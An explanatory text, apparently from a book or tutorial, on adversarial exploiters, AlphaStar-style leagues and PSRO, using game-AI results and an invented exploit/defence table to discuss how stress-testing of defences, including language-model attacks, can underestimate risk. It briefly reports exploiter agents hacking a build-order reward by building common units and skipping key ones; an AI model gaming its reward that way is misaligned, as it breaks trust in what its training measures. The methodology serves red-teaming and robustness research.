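More training can also make an exploiter worse. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained exploiters for a simple laser tag game. On average, the exploiters overtook their targets within 15 million steps but did worse after 20 million. It is therefore worth saving copies during training and retesting the best ones in new games, in case their earlier scores were lucky.

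### Why the result is only a lower bound

Suppose that training produces an exploiter e, which beats a defence D at a rate of s(e, D). The best possible exploiter does at least as well, because e is one of the candidates. Subtracting the value of the game, v, from both sides gives

s(e, D) − v ≤ exploitability(D)

The developer measures the left side, give or take sampling error, but wants to know the right side, and cannot tell from the experiment how far apart the two sides are.

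In a few games, researchers can calculate how much an exact best response, the strongest possible exploiter, would win against a fixed target. Timbers and colleagues tested exploiters against a player that picks its moves at random in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, summed over both seats. An exact best response wins 8,800. Their trained exploiter won 7,960, and an older method called local best response, which uses a short search and a poker rule of thumb, won 5,690. Relying on the older method alone would have underestimated the player's weakness by about a third.

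A more sophisticated exploiter doesn't always give a better lower bound on how exploitable the target is. Against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 522 and 763 for two versions of local best response. But when earlier researchers forced local best response to only check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won 4,020 and 3,763. This crude restriction happened to suit the target, and with it local best response won about three times as much as the general learning method. The comparison is not exact, because Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot. Since every result is a lower bound, the developer should use the highest.

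Comparing two targets by their lower bounds is risky for the same reason. Timbers and colleagues concluded from the 20% and 40% results that one AlphaZero was less exploitable than the other, even though it lost about 77% of their head-to-head games. They may be right, but the curriculum later showed that such bounds could be far too low, so the difference might only reflect which target was harder to learn against.

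### Reporting a search that found nothing

Although a win proves that the target has a weakness, a failed search may only mean that the exploiter got stuck. Tseng and colleagues trained a series of exploiters against successively retrained versions of KataGo, and three of them had poor win rates against the versions they trained on. Those results alone would suggest that the three versions were robust, but the final exploiter beat every version, including those three, even when KataGo searched deeply. They concluded that the three earlier exploiters had got stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the exploiter worse although a much better strategy exists elsewhere.

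Other failures remain unexplained. Czempin and Gleave tried the standard attack on a simple pushing game and couldn't find an exploiter that outperformed the target's usual opponent. They then added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless signals, and trained new targets. The attack worked when there were 50 possible signals. The players could always ignore the signals, so the rules hadn't made the target's task any harder. The attack method could therefore work in a game much like the original, but it's still unclear whether the original targets had a weakness that the method missed.

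A report of a failed search should let readers judge how thorough the search was. It should first state the compute used, preferably as a share of the compute used to train the target. It should also state the number of seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds give different runs.) Suppose a weakness exists and each run has a one-in-five chance of finding it. Five runs will all miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Getting that below 5% takes 14 runs. This assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share a starting point and a curriculum may miss the same weaknesses. The report should therefore also list the starting points, the exploiter's access to the target and the strengths of the target that it trained against.

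Czempin and Gleave's laser tag experiment is a decent example to follow. They trained five targets, then trained exploiters against each one with three random seeds, for twice as many steps as the targets had trained. They reported the final scores and how long the exploiters took to get ahead. They found that only some of the targets were hard to attack, which an average over all five would have hidden.

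It also helps to run the same exploiter against a target with a known weakness. If the exploiter can't find that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that they don't exist. Timbers and colleagues ran this kind of check in small games where they could calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. Against policies close to equilibrium, their method recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value.

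### Why one exploiter tends to find one weakness

Reinforcement learning makes an agent do more of whatever has already worked. Consider an exploiter that currently tries trick A in 10% of games and trick B in 0.1%, and otherwise does things that never work. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90%. The exploiter's average success rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.061. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards a choice is its probability multiplied by how far its success rate exceeds the average:

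push towards A = 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.061) ≈ 0.054

push towards B = 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.061) ≈ 0.0008

Training pushes the exploiter towards A more than sixty times as strongly as towards B, although B is the better trick. By the time A dominates, the exploiter tries B even less often than it did at the start. With a limited number of games, it may never try B again.

An exploiter that already wins almost every game gains very little by finding a second weakness. The passing exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, so a different weakness could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to its win rate. Wang and colleagues found the ring trick only after they had blocked the passing trick, even though the ring trick also works on the unblocked program and keeps working against far more search than the passing trick does. If they had stopped after their first success, they would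 have reported only the passing bug and missed the more serious problem.

A developer can block each weakness and train again, but every discovery then needs a new repair, and the repair may add a weakness of its own, as the ban on passing did. Another option is to train several exploiters from different starting points and keep the best result. Each result is a lower bound on the target's exploitability, so the highest is also a lower bound and is at least as tight as the others. *ApproxED* (2023) uses an ensemble of best responses in this way to estimate exploitability while searching for an equilibrium. But separate exploiters can all learn the same easy trick, particularly if they face the same target and get the same reward, so they need different opponents or goals to find different weaknesses.

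## Running a league of main agents and exploiters

A league gives exploiters different opponents and keeps them training while the target learns to beat the strategies they have found. The best-known league is the one DeepMind built for AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its rules in detail.

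Each StarCraft II player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once, with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All twelve started as networks trained to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During training, the league saved frozen copies of the agents and kept them available as opponents. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players.

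### The rules for each kind of agent

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% past players, 15% checks on old problems | Current main agents, or their older copies if it is losing badly | All past players |
| Adds a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
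| Returns to its starting weights | Never | Every time it adds a copy | One time in four when it adds a copy |

At AlphaStar's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps took roughly eleven hours.

The main agent is the one meant for use, so it has to do well against every opponent. In self-play, it plays the current main agents of all three races. In 15% of its games, it plays past main exploiters, as well as older main agents it can no longer beat. If there are no strong exploiters and no such older agents, those games become self-play, which then makes up half the total.

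That check is easy to get wrong. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the three roles, first looks for a past main exploiter that the main agent beats in fewer than about 30% of games. If there is none, it looks for old copies of the main agent that the agent beats in fewer than about 70%. The line that would exclude the newest copies is commented out. A main agent wins only about half its games against a copy from an hour ago, so the code can select that copy as a forgotten opponent and use the 15% share for something close to ordinary self-play.

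A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents. A newly reset one may lose almost every game and learn little from losing, so while its win rate is below 20%, it spends half its time playing older copies of the main agents. The KataGo exploiters trained with the same kind of curriculum.

League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. For example, if no member ever attacks from the air, no member has needed to practise air defence. An exploiter that learns a decent air attack could then beat them all, even if the exploiter itself is easy to beat.

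The resets are meant to keep the exploiters varied. An exploiter's frozen copy keeps its first trick in the league, so the exploiter can go back to its starting weights and look for another. A main agent never resets because it has to accumulate answers to all these tricks. A league exploiter resets about every two days on average. This is less often than a main exploiter does, so the league exploiter has longer to learn to beat a large and varied group.

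The starting weights matter a great deal. A StarCraft agent that has learned to fight on the ground gets worse when it first tries air units, so trial and error alone rarely leads it to a good air attack. A network trained on human games can already build every unit. In a small test, main agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149, while those that made full use of it reached 1,540.

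### How prioritised fictitious self-play picks opponents

Fictitious self-play means training against all past players with equal probability. It avoids some of the cycling of ordinary self-play, but as the league grows, the agent spends most of its games on opponents it already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore weight the opponents by difficulty, a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP. If w(B) is the learning agent's win rate against opponent B, the probability of playing B next is

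P(B) = f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C)), summed over all candidate opponents C

AlphaStar uses two choices of f. The "hard" weighting is (1 − w)^p, where a higher p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. DI-engine sets p to 2. The "variance" weighting is w(1 − w), which is highest for an opponent that the agent beats half the time. For an agent with three opponents:

| Win rate against the opponent | Equal probability | (1 − w)² | w(1 − w) |
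|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Under the hard weighting, for example, the opponents' weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71%, of the games.

Main agents use the hard weighting, which is the default, because it pushes them to improve their worst results instead of their average. The benefit is clearest when a single exploiter joins a large league. Suppose a main agent beats 99 past players 90% of the time and loses to one new exploiter 90% of the time. With equal probabilities, only 1% of its games are against the exploiter, and it could still win 89% overall without fixing the weakness. With (1 − w)², the exploiter gets 0.81 / (0.81 + 99 × 0.01), or 45% of games.

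The variance weighting would be useless for that purpose, since it gives win rates of 0.1 and 0.9 the same weight and the exploiter would again get 1%. This weighting suits a learner that is still weak. An exploiter that loses every game gets hardly any information about which moves were good, so it learns faster from opponents near its own level. AlphaStar uses the weighting for main exploiters and for struggling main agents.

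Under both weightings, an opponent gets no games if the agent's estimated win rate against it is exactly 1. If the agent later forgets how to beat that opponent, training games won't reveal it. AlphaStar deals with this by running separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the win rates up to date. Choosing opponents uniformly at random in a small share of training games would take less compute, and every old opponent would still come up occasionally.

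### What the exploiters added to AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a smaller setup, with only Protoss players, one map and 10 billion training steps. They rated the main agents with Elo, a score calculated from match results. They also compared whole leagues by having each league play its own equilibrium mixture of members and scoring that mixture against another league's.

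| League | Elo of main agents | Score of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The main exploiters added 153 Elo points and the league exploiters another 131, so neither kind made the other redundant. This is good evidence that training against exploiters improves the main agents as well as revealing their flaws. The comparison probably overstates the gain per unit of computing power, because AlphaStar gives every agent its own hardware, so a larger league uses more. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so the ratings partly measure how well an agent plays against that kind of opponent.

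A second experiment left out the exploiters and changed only how main agents chose their opponents. The last column gives each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Worst result against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

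Adding PFSP to self-play raises the worst result from 46% to 71% but gains only 21 Elo points, so a developer who looked only at average strength would miss the main benefit. Self-play makes an agent strong quickly, and games against past players stop it from losing to opponents it had already learned to beat.

Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league, meaning trios in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that involved an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. This gap is too large to be explained by exploiters outnumbering main agents. Main agents probably made up about 30% of the league, so just under 3% of possible trios contained only main agents. If cycles had been spread evenly across all trios, about 80,000 would have involved only main agents. So the exploiters were mostly specialists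 that beat some players and lost to others, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But they played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study them over repeated matches, and Vinyals and colleagues say the evaluation doesn't directly measure how exploitable the agents are.

### A smaller league ran out of ideas

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less hardware. Their system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on it at 1/30. Their first league closely followed AlphaStar's design and had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg.

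The agents got steadily stronger, but the league's strategies narrowed. In several repeats, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the exploiters produced little else. The reset rule was part of the problem. Han and colleagues would have needed more than ten days per period to give exploiters as many steps between resets as AlphaStar did. With fewer steps, an exploiter reset to its starting weights could hardly catch up with a main agent that never reset, and the gap grew as training went on.

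They solved this by giving exploiters different starting points and by resetting them less strictly:

- A specific exploiter starts from a network given extra training on human games with one unit or strategy, such as an attack with worker units. Han and colleagues made six such networks.
- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever earlier evolutionary exploiter does best against the main agent. This produces strong opponents, but it can also fill the league with near-copies of one attack and destabilise the main agent's training.
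- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from an earlier one that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the current main agent, picking the one closest to 50%. If none qualifies, it goes back to its original weights. It also skips any copy that another exploiter has already continued from, which encourages separate lines of attack.

The final league combined the specific starting points with the adaptive rule. Its main agent spent 25% of its games on self-play, 60% on PFSP and 15% on checks against forgotten opponents. In a week-long test with the same total hardware, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the copied league. The league as a whole scored only slightly better than the copy, but its main agents were clearly stronger, which is the hoped-for result because exploiters exist to improve the main agent.

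Han and colleagues then trained a league for 57 days and tested its main agents against expert players. The agents won all 24 games against two Master-level players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. The exploiters don't fully explain these results, because the main agent also followed some hand-written rules about what to build, and for the last 15 days a penalty kept each agent's opening play close to that of its previous frozen copy. In the week-long tests, that penalty by itself brought a large improvement.

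Hardware may not be the only reason for the narrowing. Han and colleagues found that the original AlphaStar's Zerg agent built only four types of unit in its games against human Zerg players, and a few more against the other two races. They suggest that Zerg-only games make variety hard to maintain and that training all three races together helps.

### Giving each exploiter an assignment

In 2023, another Tencent team built a smaller replica of AlphaStar and found that its exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent during training. Their paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues), concludes that an exploiter searching freely through all strategies has too little chance of finding one that beats a strong opponent. Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to try.

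A strategy here is mainly a list of the first 20 units and buildings to make. Huang and colleagues took 193 of them from human games and tracked how well the main agent did with each. Whenever an exploiter resets, it takes one of three forms:

- With probability 20%, it is an ordinary exploiter with no assigned strategy.
- With probability 30%, it is an "exploitative" exploiter. It starts from the main agent's current weights and gets a strategy from the 10% with which the main agent wins most often. Its task is to execute a good strategy better than the main agent can.
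- With probability 50%, it is an "explorative" exploiter. It starts from the human-imitating network and gets one of the 15% of strategies that the main agent follows least accurately. These are the ones that the league has hardly explored.

The exploiter keeps its strategy until the next reset, so it has time to learn it properly.

Exploiters needed a new reward to follow unusual strategies. AlphaStar's reward measured how closely the list of items an agent built matched an assigned list, and exploiters hacked it by building the common units and skipping the important ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded only the correct items before the first mistake, and trained the exploiter directly towards building the item it had missed. On six unusual strategies, exploiters with the old reward never built the last item, while those with the new reward built it 50% to 80% of the time once they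 had got that far.

Huang and colleagues then trained several versions for five days each and recorded every main agent's worst win rate against the other main agents:

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar replica | 6% |
| Exploiters with randomly chosen strategies | 12% |
| Opponent modelling | 19% |
| Exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both kinds of exploiter and opponent modelling | 50% |

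Opponent modelling trains the agent to infer what its opponent is building and rewards it for scouting. It helped about as much as the new exploiters, and the two together helped far more than either alone. This makes sense, because an agent gains little from learning to counter an unusual attack if it can't tell when the attack is coming.

After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star's worst win rate was 44% and its average was 84.1%, compared with 1% and 70.2% for the AlphaStar replica. DeepMind's original AlphaStar trained for longer and on much more hardware, so the 1% shouldn't be taken as its result. It did have a similar problem, though. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmaster players beat it easily with a "cannon rush", an early attack that builds defensive towers near the enemy base.

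Huang and colleagues also tested whether players could find weaknesses in ROA-Star over repeated games, which AlphaStar's anonymous games could not show. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professional players each played it 20 times, with breaks to study recordings and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned its habits, and it finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins out of 20. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the players hadn't found a reliable way to beat it. That is true of those 20 games, but because the win rates were falling, it is unclear whether the players would have found one in another 20.

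A trained exploiter can be a harder test than a human opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which new exploiters trained against frozen, league-trained fighting-game agents until the exploiters stopped improving. The exploiters succeeded 94% of the time on both sides of the game. League training made agents harder to exploit than some simpler methods did, but it didn't bring them near an equilibrium.

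### What a league costs

Exploiters take up most of a league's compute. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters, each with the same 32 specialised processors as a main agent, so about three quarters of the training hardware went to agents that were not meant to be deployed. In Han and colleagues' league the share was two thirds. ROA-Star used less compute by training four agents instead of twelve, each for less than a quarter as many steps, which came to about a thirteenth of AlphaStar's total steps.

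Evaluation adds to this because the number of pairings grows with the square of the league's size. Han and colleagues tested only about half of their 583 players against one another, at 100 games per pair, and still needed around 4 million games.

### Decisions for someone building a league

A league can work with very few exploiters. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) uses just one, which resets every generation and plays only the newest main agent. Even so, it seems worth having opponents that learn. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had exploitability scores of 1.20 to 1.51, while those trained against one fixed opponent scored 1.90 to 2.24. (Agents with no protection scored 6.)

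A larger computing budget can support a few exploiters with many processors each or more exploiters with fewer each. Han and colleagues' copied league had four exploiters with 16 graphics processors each, and their improved league had eight with 8 each. The improved league produced better main agents, but its exploiters also had different starting points and reset rules, so their number alone may not have mattered much.

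Some opponents can come from outside the league. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from the learning agent's own past copies and the rest from a fixed set of 20 varied policies. This takes little compute, but a fixed set can't adapt to new weaknesses. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trains agents for a card game, found that regularly playing fixed outside opponents lowered an agent's rank within the league but gave the best results against every outside opponent tested. Ranking agents only by games within the league would therefore have favoured the wrong agent for playing outsiders.

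The reset rule depends on how quickly a new exploiter can catch up. If it can challenge the current main agent within one training period, a full reset gives the most variety. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains a new exploiter from random weights after every frozen copy of the main agent, which is practical in Coup, a short bluffing game. In StarCraft, an exploiter needs to start at least from a policy trained to imitate humans, and on a small budget it may need to continue from an earlier exploiter. The builder should recheck whether new exploiters can catch up throughout training, because the main agent keeps improving and a reset rule that works early may fail later.

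The promotion threshold is the win rate at which an exploiter's frozen copy joins the league. AlphaStar's 70% is a reasonable default, but a win rate measured over too few games is unreliable. An exploiter with a true win rate of 60% has about a 12% chance of winning more than 70% of 32 games. Over ten separate batches of 32 games, its chance of passing at least once is about 71%.

In practice, the time limit may matter more than the threshold. ROA-Star used the same 70% rule, with a limit of 400 million steps for its main exploiter. Over a run of 44.2 billion steps, an exploiter that always reached the limit would have added about 110 copies to the league, and the actual number was 113. Nearly every copy therefore seems to have been added because the exploiter ran out of time. This does little harm to the main agent's training, since the hard weighting gives weak opponents few games, but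 a new copy in the league isn't evidence of a new weakness.

Choosing exploiters by overall strength alone would defeat their purpose, because it would tend to discard a specialist that beats the main agent but loses to everyone else. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, keeps a league of fixed size in which a newcomer replaces the lowest-rated member, but it also adds deliberately flawed players and old copies from outside that league for variety.

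## Choosing opponents by solving a smaller game: double oracle and PSRO

The designers of a league fix the rules for choosing opponents in advance. In AlphaStar, for example, 35% of games were set aside for self-play. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, replaces most of those rules with a calculation. It records how all the policies found so far perform against each other in a table, solves the table as a small game, and trains the next policies against the solution.

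### The double oracle algorithm

PSRO extends an older method for games whose strategies can be listed. Bighashdel and colleagues trace this method, the double oracle algorithm, to a 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues on robust planning. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each player:

1. Give each player a short list of strategies, often just one.
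2. Fill in a table of results for every pairing of listed strategies. This is the restricted game.
3. Solve the restricted game for an equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of its listed strategies.
4. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all the strategies in the full game.
5. If a best response beats the current mixture, add it to that player's list and go back to step 2. If neither does, stop.

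When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. If the game is finite, the algorithm must eventually stop. No listed strategy can beat the restricted equilibrium, so any strategy that does must be new, and the algorithm eventually runs out of new strategies to add.

This run uses the invented table of exploits and defences, starting from E1 and D1. The last two columns give each side's best response from the full game and the attack success rate it would produce.

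| Round | Exploits listed | Defences listed | Restricted value | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1 | D1 | 0.10 | E2: 0.90 | Nothing better: 0.10 |
| 2 | E1, E2 | D1 | 0.90 | Nothing better: 0.90 | D2: 0.10 |
| 3 | E1, E2 | D1, D2 | 0.367 | E3: 0.767 | Nothing better: 0.367 |
| 4 | E1, E2, E3 | D1, D2 | 0.633 | Nothing better: 0.633 | D3: 0.233 |
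| 5 | E1, E2, E3 | D1, D2, D3 | 0.50 | Nothing better: 0.50 | Nothing better: 0.50 |

Round 3 is the dangerous round to stop at, because a developer who did so would report less than half the real risk. If the defender uses D1 with probability x and D2 otherwise, E1 succeeds at a rate of 0.1x + 0.5(1 − x) and E2 at a rate of 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). These rates are equal when x is one third, and both are then 0.367. The defence therefore looks safer than the true equilibrium, where the exploiter succeeds at a rate of 0.50. But E3, which isn't in the table yet, would succeed against this defence at a rate of 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.767.

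D3 also looks like a bad choice in round 3. It would concede 0.767 to the attacker's current mixture, so the defender has no reason to add it yet. The final equilibrium uses D3 a third of the time, but its benefit only becomes clear once the attacker has E3.

The restricted value is therefore a poor measure of progress, since it rises when the attacker finds a better strategy and falls when the defender does. The best responses are more informative because they give upper and lower bounds on the value of the full game. In round 3, the defender's mixture limits the attacker to at most 0.767, and the attacker's mixture guarantees at least 0.367, so the true value lies between the two. The gap between these bounds reaches zero only when the algorithm has finished.

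Double oracle can take a long time to finish. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it may have to list every strategy, as it does for rock-paper-scissors and did in this example. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description, though some cases rely on unfavourable assumptions about which best response the oracle returns.

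### From listed strategies to learned policies

Nobody can list every policy that a neural network could represent, so Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning. In PSRO, the strategies in the table are whole policies, and the table is called the meta-game. A round goes like this:

1. Play every new pairing of policies many times and enter the average results in the table.
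2. Solve the table for a meta-strategy, which is a probability distribution over each side's policies.
3. For each side, train a new policy while drawing a frozen opponent from the other side's meta-strategy at the start of every game.
4. Add both new policies and repeat.

Step 3 is the single-exploiter training described earlier, except that the target is a mixture. An exploiter that beats one member and loses to the rest gets a low reward, so training favours attacks that work across the mixture.

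The guarantee is weaker when the best responses are learned through training. If the attacker's training run in round 3 fails to find E3, neither side has anything to add, and PSRO stops with a defence that appears to concede 0.367 but actually concedes 0.767. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that this training needs a lot of data and may not find a good best response, especially in complex tasks. The bracket around the game's value also becomes unreliable, because it's valid only if both best responses are exact.

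According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with an equilibrium meta-strategy still converges in finite games, given enough rounds, even if some searches fail, as long as every search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. That's another reason to repeat a failed search before stopping. But convergence may take far more rounds than is practical to run, and an exploiter whose starting point rules out a class of attacks may have no chance of finding them.

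The solver also treats the estimated success rates in the table as exact, so errors in them may lead it to shift weight towards a defence that did well in testing only by chance.

The guarantee also depends on the two sides having exactly opposed interests. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) says it doesn't hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. Running PSRO on AdvGame's payoffs, for example, might produce a useful population, but the equilibrium would no longer limit how badly the defender can do.

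### Which mixture to train against

A meta-solver is the procedure that turns the table into a meta-strategy. PSRO can use any meta-solver, and Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are PSRO with particular meta-solvers. Solving for a Nash equilibrium gives the double oracle algorithm. Putting all the weight on the opponent's newest policy gives iterated best response, which is the earlier approach of patching the latest attack that ended up cycling. Weighting all the opponent's policies equally gives fictitious play.

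The choice makes a large difference in round 3, when the defender has D1 and D2 and the table contains only E1 and E2:

| Meta-solver | Weight on D1 | Weight on D2 | Worst rate in the table | Worst rate including E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.367 | 0.767 |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Newest policy only | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Least exploitable mixture | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

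Nash weights look best against the known exploits, but equal weights would do better once E3 appears. This shows how a Nash solver can overfit to an incomplete table. It doesn't show that equal weights are better in general, since they waste training on bad policies.

Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every policy a minimum weight. Their method, projected replicator dynamics, raises the weights of policies that do better than average, but with K + 1 policies in the table, no weight may fall below γ/(K + 1). With ten policies and γ set to 0.1, each appears in at least 1% of games. The new policy therefore still trains against opponents that the equilibrium ignores, but trains less against the ones that currently matter most. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced rectified Nash, which instead trains a policy only against the equilibrium opponents that it already beats or ties with. This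 encourages specialists and a wider spread of results.

The last row of the table needs information from outside the table, namely how each mixture would do against an opponent that can use any strategy. Anytime PSRO estimates this by training an unrestricted opponent while it adjusts the mixture to resist that opponent. The advantage is clearest if the developer may have to stop early. For example, a game might have four policies, A to D, in which later policies always beat earlier ones. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, D beats C by 3, and every other win is by half a point. Ordinary PSRO starts with A and adds B, C and D in turn, each time putting all its weight on the newest policy. Its worst loss is 1 point, then 2, then 3, and finally 0. A developer who stopped just before the end would deploy C, although A, which is still in the population, never loses by more than 1. With exact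 calculations, anytime PSRO's worst loss never rises, because it can always go back to an earlier mixture.

In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that no meta-solver that uses only the table can avoid the problem completely. For any such meta-solver and any game size, they can construct a symmetric zero-sum game on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In one of these games, the equilibrium uses only three of 100 strategies, and a solver designed with knowledge of the full game would need at most five additions.

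These are worst cases built to defeat a particular solver, and nobody has that full knowledge in a real application. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by training several candidate policies, each against a different mixture. They estimate how exploitable the population's best mixture would be with each candidate added, then add the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to make that estimate. Their method, Global PSRO, reached lower exploitability than earlier variants for the same number of game interactions. The method still uses learned opponents to evaluate candidates, so a weakness that all of those opponents miss won't affect which candidate is added.

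The mixture used for training can also differ from the one used for deployment. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a separate solver for each and searched for better ones with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The search produced SHOR-PSRO, a complicated method that was competitive with the best human designs across 18 games. Li and colleagues then reduced it to PM-PSRO, a much simpler method that generalised better beyond the four games used in the search. They calculated every best response and table entry exactly, which isolates the effect of the solver but doesn't show how well either method works with the failed best-response searches and noisy results of ordinary PSRO.

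A fair comparison of two populations needs the same evaluation method for both, because otherwise a difference between solvers can look like a difference in what the populations contain. In round 3, for example, the same pair of defences concedes 0.767 if the developer mixes them by Nash and 0.633 with the least exploitable mixture. Bighashdel and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman that recommends always using the least exploitable mixture, regardless of how each population was trained.

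### More varied policies

Many variants leave the meta-solver alone and change the reward for new policies. Usually they add a bonus for being different from the existing population:

objective = expected payoff + λ × diversity

where λ sets how much payoff the new policy may give up for novelty. "Different" can mean acting differently, or getting a different pattern of results against the population. Two attack prompts in different languages may look nothing alike and still use the same flaw, so the first measure would count them as diverse and the second might not.

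Extra variety doesn't necessarily make the mixture harder to exploit, because a policy can have an unusual pattern of results simply by playing badly. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proposes a diversity measure and shows that increasing it guarantees a better approximation to an equilibrium. The measure rewards policies that behave in ways no mixture of the existing ones can reproduce. The paper's method, PSD-PSRO, estimates the measure from the situations and actions seen in play. It produced less exploitable policies than earlier PSRO variants.

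Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A-PSRO*, aim at the worst case directly. They define a strategy's advantage as its payoff against its own best response:

V(π) = U(π, BR(π))

A strategy with a higher V has a better worst case. In a zero-sum game, every local maximum of V is also a global maximum, so a search that keeps improving V won't get stuck at a poor solution. From the current equilibrium mixture, A-PSRO tries a small step towards each strategy in the game and keeps the one that raises V most. In round 3 of the example, double oracle's rule gave no reason to add D3, but a 10% step towards D3 would cut the defender's worst rate from 0.767 to 0.70.

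But calculating this step requires the E3 row, which double oracle's defender hadn't seen. In their 2023 version, Hu and colleagues tested A-PSRO on games already written out as payoff tables, including one derived from AlphaStar. Exploitability fell in all of them, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, with little extra running time. These results are impressive for games with a complete list of strategies, but no such list exists for attacks on a language model. A learned substitute for the best response would bring back the uncertainty that A-PSRO avoids.

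### What the table costs

Training the new policies looks like the expensive part of PSRO, but filling in the table can cost more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, calculate that if n players have M policies each and every entry takes K games, the latest additions require

(Mⁿ − (M − 1)ⁿ) × K

new games. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, that is about 3.4 million games, while training one best response usually takes around 10,000. The two-player case is much less extreme, with 19,000 games for the table at the same point. The number keeps growing, though, and PSRO often runs for more than 100 rounds even in Leduc poker.

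Their solution is to reuse the games that the new policy plays during training. The resulting table is rough, because the policy was still changing as it played, but good enough to pick out weak policies. The method keeps a fixed number of policies, about 30 in their tests, and removes a weak one whenever it adds another. To choose which one, it sets aside the policies used by the current equilibrium, solves the game among the rest, and repeats until every policy belongs to a group. It then removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. Removing the policy with the lowest average score could discard the only one that beats a strong opponent, and removing policies at random gave clearly worse results.

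Compared with ordinary PSRO, this cut running time by a factor of 2.58 in Leduc poker, 1.81 in two-player Goofspiel (a bidding game) and 6.23 in three-player Goofspiel. It also reduced exploitability in the two-player games. The drawback is that the developer has no accurate table at the end from which to calculate the final mixture. A safety team should keep the removed exploiters for later tests.

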